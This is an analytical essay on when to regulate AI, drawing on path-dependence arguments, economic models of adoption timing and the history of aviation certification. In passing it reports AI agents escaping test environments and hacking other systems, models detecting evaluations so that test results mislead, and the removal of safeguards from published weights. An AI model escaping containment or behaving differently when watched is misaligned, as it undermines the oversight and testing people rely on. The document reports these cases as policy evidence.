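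This criticism is weaker when the technology endangers people who do not buy it. The owner of a safer design can profit from it only if customers will pay for the safety, and they have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Liebowitz and Margolis also concede that they are less confident of self-correction outside markets, including in the law.

However, a regulator gains nothing from acting early if nobody can yet tell which design is safer, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. His remedy of keeping several options open could still help, and the next section examines their value.

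### Political power

As an industry grows, it also gains money, employees, customers who depend on it and allies in government, so it may be able to block rules that it could not have blocked when it was small. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how AI companies and American officials cite competition with China as a reason to avoid regulation. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. The industry already had considerable political influence but was still asking for the leniency that people usually reserve for a young one, and Vice President Vance said that year that excessive regulation could kill it "just as it's taking off".

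These events show that AI companies have powerful allies, but not that the companies would have opposed the same rules less effectively in 2020. Few legislators were interested in frontier AI then, and a small industry can escape regulation because nobody is paying attention to it. Growth brings scrutiny as well as influence, and the obligations on American industry increased from the late nineteenth century even as it became richer. Large companies may even welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals.

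The political argument is most convincing for a rule that would take away an established source of profit. A company that has never earned money from a practice has less reason to fight a ban on it and has no customers who would complain.

### What AI developers can take back

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can patch, restrict or withdraw it within hours, unless someone has stolen the weights. This is a good reason to require stricter tests before a developer publishes weights than before it offers access to a hosted model. The reason depends more on the model's capability and little on the industry's age, because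 a model that can do little damage does not need to be recalled, and publication remains irreversible as the industry matures.

Institutions become dependent on AI more gradually. A hospital that uses a model to prioritise patients might be able to change supplier in months, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to do that work, rebuilding the team could take years. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that many products rely on the same few models, so one defect can spread to all of them. A duty to keep a working fallback would cost the hospital little at the start, while it still had experienced staff.

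Lock-in from investment is harder to judge. Developers have spent heavily on data centres, chips and software suited to large neural networks, and a safer system that worked on different principles would start far behind, as rival reactors did. But AI chips become obsolete within several years, and developers have often changed their training methods. Overall, lock-in seems strong for published weights, moderate for institutions, and uncertain for the underlying design.

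### Rising stakes

The rising-stakes argument can succeed even if no design is locked in. Its first premise is that the harm from each failure grows faster than the chance of failure falls. Suppose experience cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%, while greater capability raises the damage from $10 million to $1 billion. The expected harm per year rises from $1 million to $20 million, even though a failure is only one-fifth as likely.

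Greater capability can also reduce harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so whether the stakes rise depends on which side benefits more and sooner.

The argument's next premise is that regulators need years to prepare. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while the bill was under negotiation. Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away, a law takes two years to pass, and an agency then needs two more to hire experts and develop tests. If the legislature starts today, the agency will be ready a year after the capability appears, rather than the four years it would take if the legislature waited for the capability first.

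The delay matters most if some failures can't be undone. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which border closures and lockdowns do far more good before the disease has spread, even though officials know less then. An outbreak that begins with 10 people and doubles every three days reaches about 10,000 people in a month. Officials who spend that month gathering evidence will know much more about the disease, but it will be too late to isolate just the first 10 patients. Kolt and colleagues infer that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time. The comparison fits a stolen model, which people can copy quickly, better than it fits a biased hiring program, which an employer can correct at any stage.

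If all these premises hold, the law and the agency must exist before the dangerous capability does. But this doesn't mean that every developer needs a licence now. The law could give the agency light powers over current models, so that its staff learn how to test them, and reserve stricter duties for models above a threshold. The agency would then have to recognise in time when a model crosses that threshold.

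### California's argument from history

In September 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on frontier developers, and asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) replied in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should not wait for harm before acting. They note that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

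Bommasani and colleagues draw on three histories. The first, the early design of the internet, shows how technical decisions can persist after their risks become clear. The original email protocol, for example, did not verify who had sent a message, and engineers have been adding checks ever since. In the second, tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left consumers ill-informed and weakened state laws that might have protected them. In the third, energy companies had documented the risks of climate change internally. The researchers conclude that governments have limited periods in which action is easy and should use them to make companies disclose information and let outsiders check it.

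They also had recent evidence that warning times in AI can be short. In February 2025 the developer Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. By May it had released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In three months, a legislature can only use powers it already has.

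The histories support some early duties better than others. The tobacco industry was already old when its companies hid the evidence, so that case is more about secrecy than timing. The internet case supports early attention to design, but the network's openness also helped it grow, and a security rule from the 1970s might have suppressed useful applications along with fraud. In all three cases, governments did too little. If Bommasani and colleagues had given equal space to rules that came too early or did harm, such as California's own flammability test for furniture, the lesson would have been less clear.

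They do mention building codes, seat belts and pesticide rules as successes, and they warn that AI companies may not behave like tobacco companies. Their proposals are also modest: transparency, outside testing, whistleblower protection and an incident-reporting system. They take no position on any particular bill. Many people who oppose early licensing could accept most of these measures.

### The case for resilience

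The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the assumption that society may get no second chance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to change how they worked to make full use of them. They expect AI to spread through important activities at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to notice and correct problems.

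Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety depends on how people use a model, so developers can't ensure it through the model's design alone. A model that writes a persuasive email often has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, and an email provider that scans for scams is better placed to stop the fraud. They therefore prefer resilience, in Wildavsky's sense, to restrictions on who may build or obtain powerful models. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone.

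Resilience requires work before harm occurs, and Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They disagree with supporters of strict early rules mainly about whether to limit development and release early.

Their argument is strongest where many organisations must make separate decisions before AI can do much harm, as in medicine or banking. It is weaker where one malicious user can cause serious harm alone, or where the harm comes before any customer has the product, as when AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments in 2026 and hacked other systems. The speed of defence matters too. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer.

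### Rules aimed at the wrong hazard

Early rules can also target the wrong danger. A limit on train speeds, for example, would not have prevented boiler explosions. SB 1047, a vetoed AI bill, risked the same mistake by relying heavily on the amount of computation used in training. Bommasani and colleagues note that much of the progress in the months after the veto came from letting models use more computation when answering. A rule based only on training computation would have missed part of this improvement.

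Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies redesign products to fall outside regulated categories, so compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz argues from general features of complex systems and offers little evidence from enforcement, but companies have an obvious incentive to do this.

The harm from a mistaken rule depends on the kind of duty it imposes. If a legislature bans a useful method or requires a bad one, developers may build their products around the mistake. If it requires companies to report the wrong kind of incident, they waste some money, and legislators may learn from the reports that the law needs to change. Uncertainty about the hazard is therefore a better objection to early design standards than to early reporting duties.

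### Whether weak early rules help

Early rules that can pass a legislature are often weak, and people who want strict rules disagree about whether to accept them. Those in favour think a weak rule could prepare for a stronger one in several ways. Disclosure and whistleblower protection can expose alarming behaviour. If developers must notify the government of large training runs, a regulator can learn which of them it may need to regulate. A small standards body can gain expertise and receive more powers later.

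Critics worry that legislators will pass a weak law and consider the matter settled. Tests may also give people false reassurance. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. When they do, a good result may be a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

Psychologists have studied a loosely similar question, whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. A 1983 review by Beaman and colleagues of fifteen years of these experiments found a small effect, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite one. How individuals respond to a researcher is also a poor guide to how legislatures behave. A weak AI law seems more likely to lead to a stronger one if it produces information that outsiders can see and names an agency that must respond to it than if it only requires a private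 risk assessment that stays in the developer's files.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the lock-in argument by measuring what it costs hospitals, banks and government offices to replace an AI model or to work without one. If these costs rise sharply with each year of use, early rules on dependence are worth more. Researchers could also study whether developers adopt safer methods once someone demonstrates them. If developers do so promptly without any legal duty, the market is correcting itself much as Liebowitz and Margolis predict. If they decline because the methods are slightly slower or more expensive, the lock-in argument is stronger.

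The pattern of accidents matters more to the rising-stakes argument than their number. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be better supported if serious failures usually followed smaller ones of the same kind, and if people fixed the cause in between. A severe failure with no such precursor would be strong evidence against it, as would a large jump in dangerous ability from one model to the next.

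The most useful measurement may be a comparison of two delays: how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from the first model that has it to models almost anyone can obtain, and how long defenders and regulators need to prepare. If similar models are widely available after six months and a defence takes eighteen, society is exposed for a year, and restrictions on release might be justified. If the defence takes three months, a regulator could wait for the capability to appear before acting. The result will probably differ between computer security and biology.

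## Formal models of when to tighten and when to loosen

Economists have turned several of these arguments into mathematical models. They can use these to work out which facts would favour strict rules early or later, but not how dangerous AI is. Most build on the idea, from environmental economics, that it can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions such as whether to build in a wilderness. If better information will arrive later, waiting preserves the chance to act on it. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value. *Metis AI* (2026) points out that people who treat such a decision as a one-off calculation will underestimate this value.

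Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model. Publication would bring society $100 million if the model is safe and cost it $150 million if the model is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 30%. The expected gain from publishing today is 70% of $100 million minus 30% of $150 million, or $25 million. Now suppose that a year of tests would show whether the model is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. The developer would then publish only if the model is safe, for an expected gain of 70% of $90 million, or $63 million. Waiting would still be worthwhile if the delay reduced the benefit by as much as $64 million.

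Waiting loses its advantage if the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose the developer runs the model on its own servers and, if it is dangerous, shuts it down after a year, by which time it has done $15 million of harm, a tenth of its potential. Immediate release is then worth $65.5 million, slightly more than waiting. Waiting also has no advantage if the tests would reveal nothing.

Option value can also favour acting sooner. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the trade-off in climate policy, where knowledge improves every year but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Delay can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and nearby tipping points favour early action, and studies with realistic climate figures usually find that acting early is better. A legislature that delays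 an AI law avoids committing itself, but developers may close off other options in the meantime, so the better choice depends on which mistake would be easier to correct.

### Learning by waiting

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built option value into a model of a whole economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may cause what they call a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Four quantities matter most:

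- μ is the probability, on the evidence so far, that the technology will cause a disaster.
- λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one. A λ of 0.05 a year means an average wait of 20 years.
- η is the chance that a sector already using the technology cannot give it up after the disaster.
- g is the yearly growth in the technology's capability. Damage grows at the same rate, because people who misuse the technology benefit from the same improvements.

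Each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring. By Bayes' rule, the belief μ changes at the rate −λμ(1−μ). If μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, then μ falls to about 13% after ten quiet years, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty. This is learning by waiting, because the reassurance from a quiet year does not depend on how many sectors use the technology.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial probability that the technology is harmful (μ), a disaster rate of 0.05 a year if it is (λ), and a 50% chance that a sector using it cannot switch back after a disaster (η). They chose 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses as well. The yearly damage after a disaster ranges from one to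 five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years. Their formula implies that even the least harmful sectors should wait about 18 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because it increases the loss from a permanent mistake. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about $71 if growth is 2.6% and $500 if it is 3.8%. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefit lies in the distant future.

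This result depends on the discount rate. At a rate of 5%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 36 years with slower growth and 32 with faster growth, which reverses the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. The forty and sixty years are therefore poor guides to how quickly AI should spread. Their result on how policy should change during adoption is more useful.

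### When the tax should rise

Companies in the model adopt too early, because other people bear part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this. For each sector, the best tax is

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here δ is the damage to society per unit of capability, γ is the part of that damage that falls on the company, Q is the technology's capability and ρ is the discount rate. Using the figures for slower growth, the initial tax is 36% of output in a sector where a disaster would cost outsiders as much each year as the sector produces.

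Only μ and Q change over time. Capability grows at the rate g, which pushes the tax up. The belief in a disaster shrinks at the proportional rate λ(1−μ), which pushes it down. The tax therefore changes at the rate

g − λ(1−μ)

and it rises whenever capability grows faster than the fear of disaster fades. Some examples, all with μ at 20%:

| λ (average wait for a disaster) | Growth in capability, g | Yearly change in the tax |
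|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (20 years) | 2.6% | −1.4% |
| 0.05 (20 years) | 3.8% | −0.2% |
| 0.03 (33 years) | 2.6% | +0.2% |
| 0.02 (50 years) | 2.6% | +1.0% |

A hazard that takes longer to appear calls for a rising tax, because we learn less about it from each year without harm. With λ at 0.03, the tax rises for about 16 years and then falls, because the belief that the hazard exists shrinks proportionally faster as it gets lower. In the long run, the tax approaches zero only if λ is greater than g.

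Whether a burden is rising also depends on how one measures it. In the last row, the tax grows by 1% a year but output grows by 2.6%, so the tax takes a shrinking share of output. In quiet years, that share falls whatever the values of λ and g. The model supports a tax that grows in absolute terms on a fast-improving technology, but it supports one that grows as a share of output only if the danger starts to look more likely.

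In the model, the regulator sees only whether a disaster has occurred, so μ falls until one does. Real regulators also see near misses and worrying test results, which can raise μ. A warning that raised μ from 10% to 30% would immediately triple the optimal tax. With λ at 0.05, μ would then take 27 years without a disaster or another warning to return to 10%. A regulator that followed this logic would lower the burden gradually while nothing went wrong and raise it suddenly after a warning.

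### From a tax to a safety obligation

A tax on use differs from a safety obligation because it discourages people from using the technology without making any single use safer. Companies in the model also have no way to reduce the danger by testing. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best.

On one interpretation, the tax can still be a guide to safety duties. It equals the harm a company can expect to impose on others, so it is also the most society should pay for a duty that removes this harm. If the tax would be 36% of output, a testing regime that costs 10% of output and prevents most of the harm is worth having. If quiet years reduced the tax to 8%, the same regime would cost more than it saved. This comparison ignores changes in the cost of testing, which could fall with experience or rise as models become harder to assess.

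Acemoglu and Lensman also analyse a regulatory sandbox, which more closely resembles a prior rule. Sectors with low potential damage may adopt the technology freely, and the others must wait until a set date. This can succeed where a uniform tax fails, because the tax delays everyone without changing the order in which companies adopt. For example, AI-generated disinformation might damage democracy while earning money for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt. A sandbox can hold back the most harmful uses until the technology looks safer, but the regulator has to know roughly which uses those are.

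### Learning only through use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that many harms stay hidden until people use a technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) in effect turns Wildavsky's case for trial and error into a model.

The model has two periods. In the first, society chooses what share of the economy, x, will adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm is also x, so full adoption would reveal for certain whether AI is harmful. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 4, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

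Suppose μ is 20% and society can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 in the first period. The 80% chance that AI is safe and society keeps it adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for a total of 0.92. Adopting nothing at first and everything later, without having learned anything, is worth only 0.18, so society should adopt fully at once.

If society cannot withdraw AI, the payoff becomes

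(x + 0.9)(1 − 4μ) + 2.7μx(1 − x)

The first part is the expected value of adopting a share x now and the rest later, whatever happens. The second part is the gain from discovering harm in time, which requires that AI is harmful (μ), that the harm comes to light (x), and that part of the economy is still uncommitted (1 − x). This gain is zero if nobody adopts now, because no harm is discovered, or if everyone does, because the discovery comes too late. At 20% the best share to adopt now is about 69%.

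With μ raised to 28%, the first period has an expected loss of 0.12, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt AI at all. If the planner can learn and withdraw, full adoption is worth 0.53, because the information justifies the early loss. If adoption is irreversible, the best share is about 42%, but the expected gain is only 0.03.

The threshold at which society should adopt nothing also depends on whether adoption is reversible. If it is, the threshold is μ = (1+δ)b/(d+δb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period. (The conference draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its own payoff.) With these numbers, the threshold is about 39% for reversible adoption and about 29% for irreversible adoption.

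Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which tests can reveal harm without any use. The table adds tests that would detect a harmful technology half of the time:

| How society learns | Can it withdraw AI? | Share to adopt at once if μ is 20% | Share to adopt at once if μ is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Only from use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Only from use | No | 69% | 42% |
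| From tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From tests | No | 0% | 0% |

When μ is 20% and adoption can't be reversed, the best plan changes from adopting 69% immediately to adopting nothing until the tests are finished. Waiting is better than immediate adoption as long as the tests would catch more than about 37% of harmful technologies. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by the journal Economic Policy, concludes that a pause is justified only if people can learn about the harms during it.

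The ability to withdraw AI is also valuable in itself. At 20%, it raises the expected value from 0.43 to 0.92, a gain of about half what safe AI would yield in a full period. A duty to keep a working fallback, or to release a model in a form the developer can recall, could therefore be very valuable under the same conditions in which Gans recommends rapid adoption. His argument also relies on companies reporting harm, as does any case for learning from use.

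The model's weakest assumption is that the chance of discovering harm equals the share of the economy that adopts. If a trial in a tenth of the economy were certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful, then even if that tenth could never go back, the trial would be worth 0.69 at a μ of 20%, compared with 0.43 for the 69% rollout. Gans himself recommends small experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024). In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox trial, and after a trial it decides whether to release or withdraw the product. However, *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, finds that early deployment does not necessarily produce useful lessons, since they may apply only to a system that the company soon replaces.

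Gans was thinking mainly of harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then reduce. His model, like Wildavsky's argument, fits poorly when the first sign of a hazard is a catastrophe.

### When the company knows more than the regulator

In both models a single planner sees all the evidence, but a developer usually learns about its product before a regulator does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes this information gap and combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In each period a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The company has a stronger incentive to proceed than society does, because it bears only part of the harm or captures an unusually large part of the gains. The regulator does not know what the company will learn or exactly how strong its incentive is.

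Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on the scale of the technology in each period that the regulator resets as its own information changes. Scale could mean the computation used in training or the number of users. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and may go as slowly as it likes. For example, a regulator might set the cap at 10 this year and expect to raise it to 20 next year, but keep it at 10 if test results are bad.

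They prove that this policy is robust, meaning that it gives society the best possible worst-case result across everything the company might learn and every degree of keenness the model allows. No policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator could achieve alone, because the company might learn nothing extra. A company under the cap never makes things worse than that, because it can depart from the regulator's plan only by going more slowly, and it will do so only if it has bad news or expects that some may come.

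A simple example shows why society should welcome a company's voluntary decision to stop. Suppose that a safe technology is worth 100 to both the company and society, while a dangerous one causes a loss of 200 for society and 50 for the company. The company wants to stop if the chance of danger is above two-thirds, and society wants to stop if it is above one-third, so whenever the company stops voluntarily, society also wants it to stop. The cap is needed when the chance of danger is between one-third and two-thirds, because the company then wants to continue and society does not.

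They also prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never has reason to replace it, whatever has happened so far. This matters because a company may ignore a rule if it expects the regulator to back down. Every robust policy has to use the same cap and let the company reach it without a net penalty. A robust policy could also reward the company for scaling up to the cap, but the regulator would later want to remove the reward because it might tempt a company with bad news to continue. The adaptive speed limit avoids this problem because it uses the cap without a reward.

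An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why an ordinary tax on development can fail. It describes a company that becomes slightly more optimistic each time it scales up without a disaster. The company remains just confident enough to pay the tax and continue, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop development. There is no limit to how bad the outcome can be. A hard cap stops the company no matter how optimistic it has become.

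The drawback of this guarantee is that a company with sound private evidence that its technology is safe must still stop at the cap if it cannot convince the regulator. The theorems also don't determine where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That is a judgement about the evidence, and someone who read the evidence differently could accept both theorems and still want a low cap now.

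### When safety research needs time

Time can allow researchers to make a technology safer, as well as to learn how dangerous it already is. The economist Li Gan models this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), in which one developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers an 18-month period, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, which has a 75% probability over the period if development continues at full speed.

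A pause gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger of every later model, but the current model remains in use and could cause a catastrophe in the meantime. The value of a month's pause is therefore mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger from the current model during that month. At the start, m = 0.086, A = 1.386 and w = 0.002, so the value is 0.117. This means a one-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

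An early pause usually helps more, because the current model is still fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. By month 16, a pause does more harm than good if safety research keeps its usual share of computing power. A year-long pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe to 15% if the freed computing power goes to safety research.

A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings become obsolete, though neither change has much effect alone. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to pause is around month nine, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

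Gan also shows how a constant rule, such as a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe, can become a growing burden. Without new safety research, the final model would exceed Gan's cap 57 times over, and bringing it below the cap would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. A rule that fixes the share of computing power reserved for safety imposes a predictable burden, but the danger then depends on how productive the research is, which nobody has measured. Gan takes the figures from judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the percentages.

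### Which assumption drives which answer

| Main assumption | Best policy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Harms become known with time, and use is hard to reverse | Begin with little use and expand it as quiet years pass | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Capability grows faster than the fear of disaster fades | Raise the tax on use | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| Harms appear only in use, and society can withdraw the technology | Adopt widely unless danger is very likely, and withdraw if harm appears | Gans |
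| Harms appear only in use, and society cannot withdraw the technology | Adopt in part, or not at all if danger is likely enough | Gans |
| The company knows more than the regulator and is keener to proceed | Cap the scale and move the cap with the evidence | Koh and Sanguanmoo |
| Safety research makes later models less dangerous | Pause early, unless later research is much better and early findings fade | Gan |

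These assumptions can all hold at once for different uses of AI. Tests before release can show whether a model helps people make weapons, but its effect on how children learn will probably appear only once schools use it.

### Rivals, lobbying and mistaken regulators

None of these four models includes a rival state that makes its own decisions. Gan represents the rival only as a 12-month limit on delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise finds that a leading developer could pause alone for about 12 months before its closest follower overtook it, but this result mostly reflects an assumption that the follower would need about that long to catch up.

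Other models focus on competition. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies that face a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that two rivals can keep to a slower pace if each expects the other to respond to any breach by racing for ever. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make such cooperation harder. A government can solve the problem among its own companies by imposing the same duty on all of them, but regulation between sovereign states is much more difficult, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A strict duty that would be right for a single planner could therefore do less good if one country imposes it alone, especially if that country's lead is short.

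The models also leave out lobbying. A company that hides a warning keeps μ lower than it should be, which lowers the best tax too. Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy removes the regulator's own reasons to change course, but it does not stop companies from persuading the legislature to change the regulator's instructions. The models do not count the inventions that an obligation may discourage, an effect that Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have measured for medical implants.

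Finally, regulators make mistakes that are hard to detect. Suppose a regulator in Acemoglu and Lensman's model believes that λ is 0.05 when it is really 0.02, with μ starting at 20% and capability growing by 2.6% a year. Over ten years without a disaster, it will cut the tax by about 15% when it should have raised it by about 10%. The regulator will learn little about its error from those years, because the chance of seeing no disaster is 92% if λ is 0.05 and 96% if it is 0.02.

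## Aircraft certification and the exemption for crewed spaceflight

Congress first required safety certificates for aircraft in 1926, when the airline industry barely existed. The officials who oversaw early American aviation had many accidents to study, which helped because a regulator learns little from years without them. In 2004, by contrast, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also regulates aircraft, from making most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. The two cases allow a rough comparison of strict and light early rules, although aeroplanes and rockets differ in many other ways.

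### Why the aviation industry asked for rules

Before 1926, federal law did not require pilots to hold a licence or aircraft to pass an inspection. Many pilots flew surplus planes from the First World War, and some made a living from stunts and short joyrides. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes an airline industry that faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance or network of airports.

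Passengers and insurers had no easy way to tell a sound aircraft from a dangerous one, and a crash by one careless operator frightened customers away from all airlines. A careful airline could not solve these problems alone. According to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, people with commercial interests in air transport therefore pushed the government to set safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs thinks this was not quite accurate. Manufacturers distrusted one another, and some congressmen feared giving Hoover's department too much power.

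President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. According to the FAA, the act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents, and also to set up airways and navigation aids. The industry thus received help along with its new duties. Congress had begun to subsidise private airlines a year earlier through contracts to carry mail.

Airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and more than 150,000 in 1929. WTOP's *America 250*, a news feature, attributes this growth to trust in safety standards, but nobody has separated that effect from those of mail contracts, better aircraft and the excitement over Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing in 1927. The FAA also has an obvious reason to credit regulation. Better evidence is that the companies themselves asked for duties they would have to pay for.

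Few people expected the first rules to be right. An expert committee that Hoover had helped set up advised Congress to start legislating anyway, because "Perfection cannot and will not be achieved in [any] initial law".

### How a type certificate works

A type certificate is the government's approval of an aircraft design. The Department of Commerce issued the first in March 1927, for a small biplane. For a modern airliner, the process has six main steps:

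1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which safety standards the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the standards did not foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each standard, whether by calculation, ground test or flight test.
3. The manufacturer does the tests. For example, the wings must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half of the exits. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophic failure should be below about one in a billion per hour of flight.
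4. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and the agency issues the type certificate if the design complies.
5. The manufacturer shows that its factory can reproduce the design reliably. Each finished aircraft then receives its own airworthiness certificate.
6. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer must report certain failures. The FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of the type, or ground them all.

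A new design must generally meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for a certificate. As the FAA adds standards, duties rise for new designs, while older ones may keep flying under their original standards unless the FAA orders a change. A manufacturer can amend an old certificate to cover a modified version, and the unchanged parts can often stay under the older standards. This avoids repeating tests on proven parts, but it gives manufacturers a reason to keep modifying an old design when a new one might be safer.

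### From a small office to a federal agency

Congress usually strengthened the system after accidents. A 1935 airliner crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting and prompted a Senate investigation. In 1938 Congress moved aviation regulation from the Department of Commerce to a separate authority, which also controlled fares and routes. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 then gave a single new agency, the forerunner of today's FAA, responsibility for both safety rules and air traffic control. By 2011, federal aviation regulations filled 3,600 pages, according to *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011). The page count overstates how much stricter the rules had become, since many covered things that did not exist in 1926, such as jet engines.

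The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed most federal control over fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in force. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, the Act also stopped states from regulating fares and routes themselves. Airlines competed harder after 1978 and flying continued to become safer, so a government can free an industry to compete without relaxing its safety duties.

### Why flying became safer

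| Period | Flights covered | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | US airlines | About 1 fatal accident per million miles |
| 1959 | United States or Canada | 1 fatal accident per 25,000 flights |
| 1968–77 | Worldwide | 1 passenger death per 350,000 boardings |
| 2018–22 | Worldwide | 1 passenger death per 13.7 million boardings |
| Recent years | United States or European Union | 1 fatal accident per 29 million flights |

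The worldwide figures come from the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett. At the 1929 rate, a 200-mile flight had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal accident. So the risk per flight fell roughly fivefold over the next thirty years and more than a thousandfold after that. Most of the improvement came long after certification began, so requiring a certificate was not enough by itself.

Part of the later fall came from jet engines, which replaced piston engines on most long routes in the 1960s and failed far less often. Radar, simulators and better weather forecasts also helped, and airlines would have adopted some of these without any legal duty.

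Aviation safety depends heavily on how aircraft are operated. Most small private planes, like airliners, have certified designs and licensed pilots, yet they have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, while American airlines have had many years with none. Airlines use two pilots, train them repeatedly and fly more reliable aircraft. Certification also seems to matter. In 2011, amateur-built planes, which need no type certificate, made up nearly 10% of the American private fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents. Some of that gap may arise because their pilots are often flying an unfamiliar machine.

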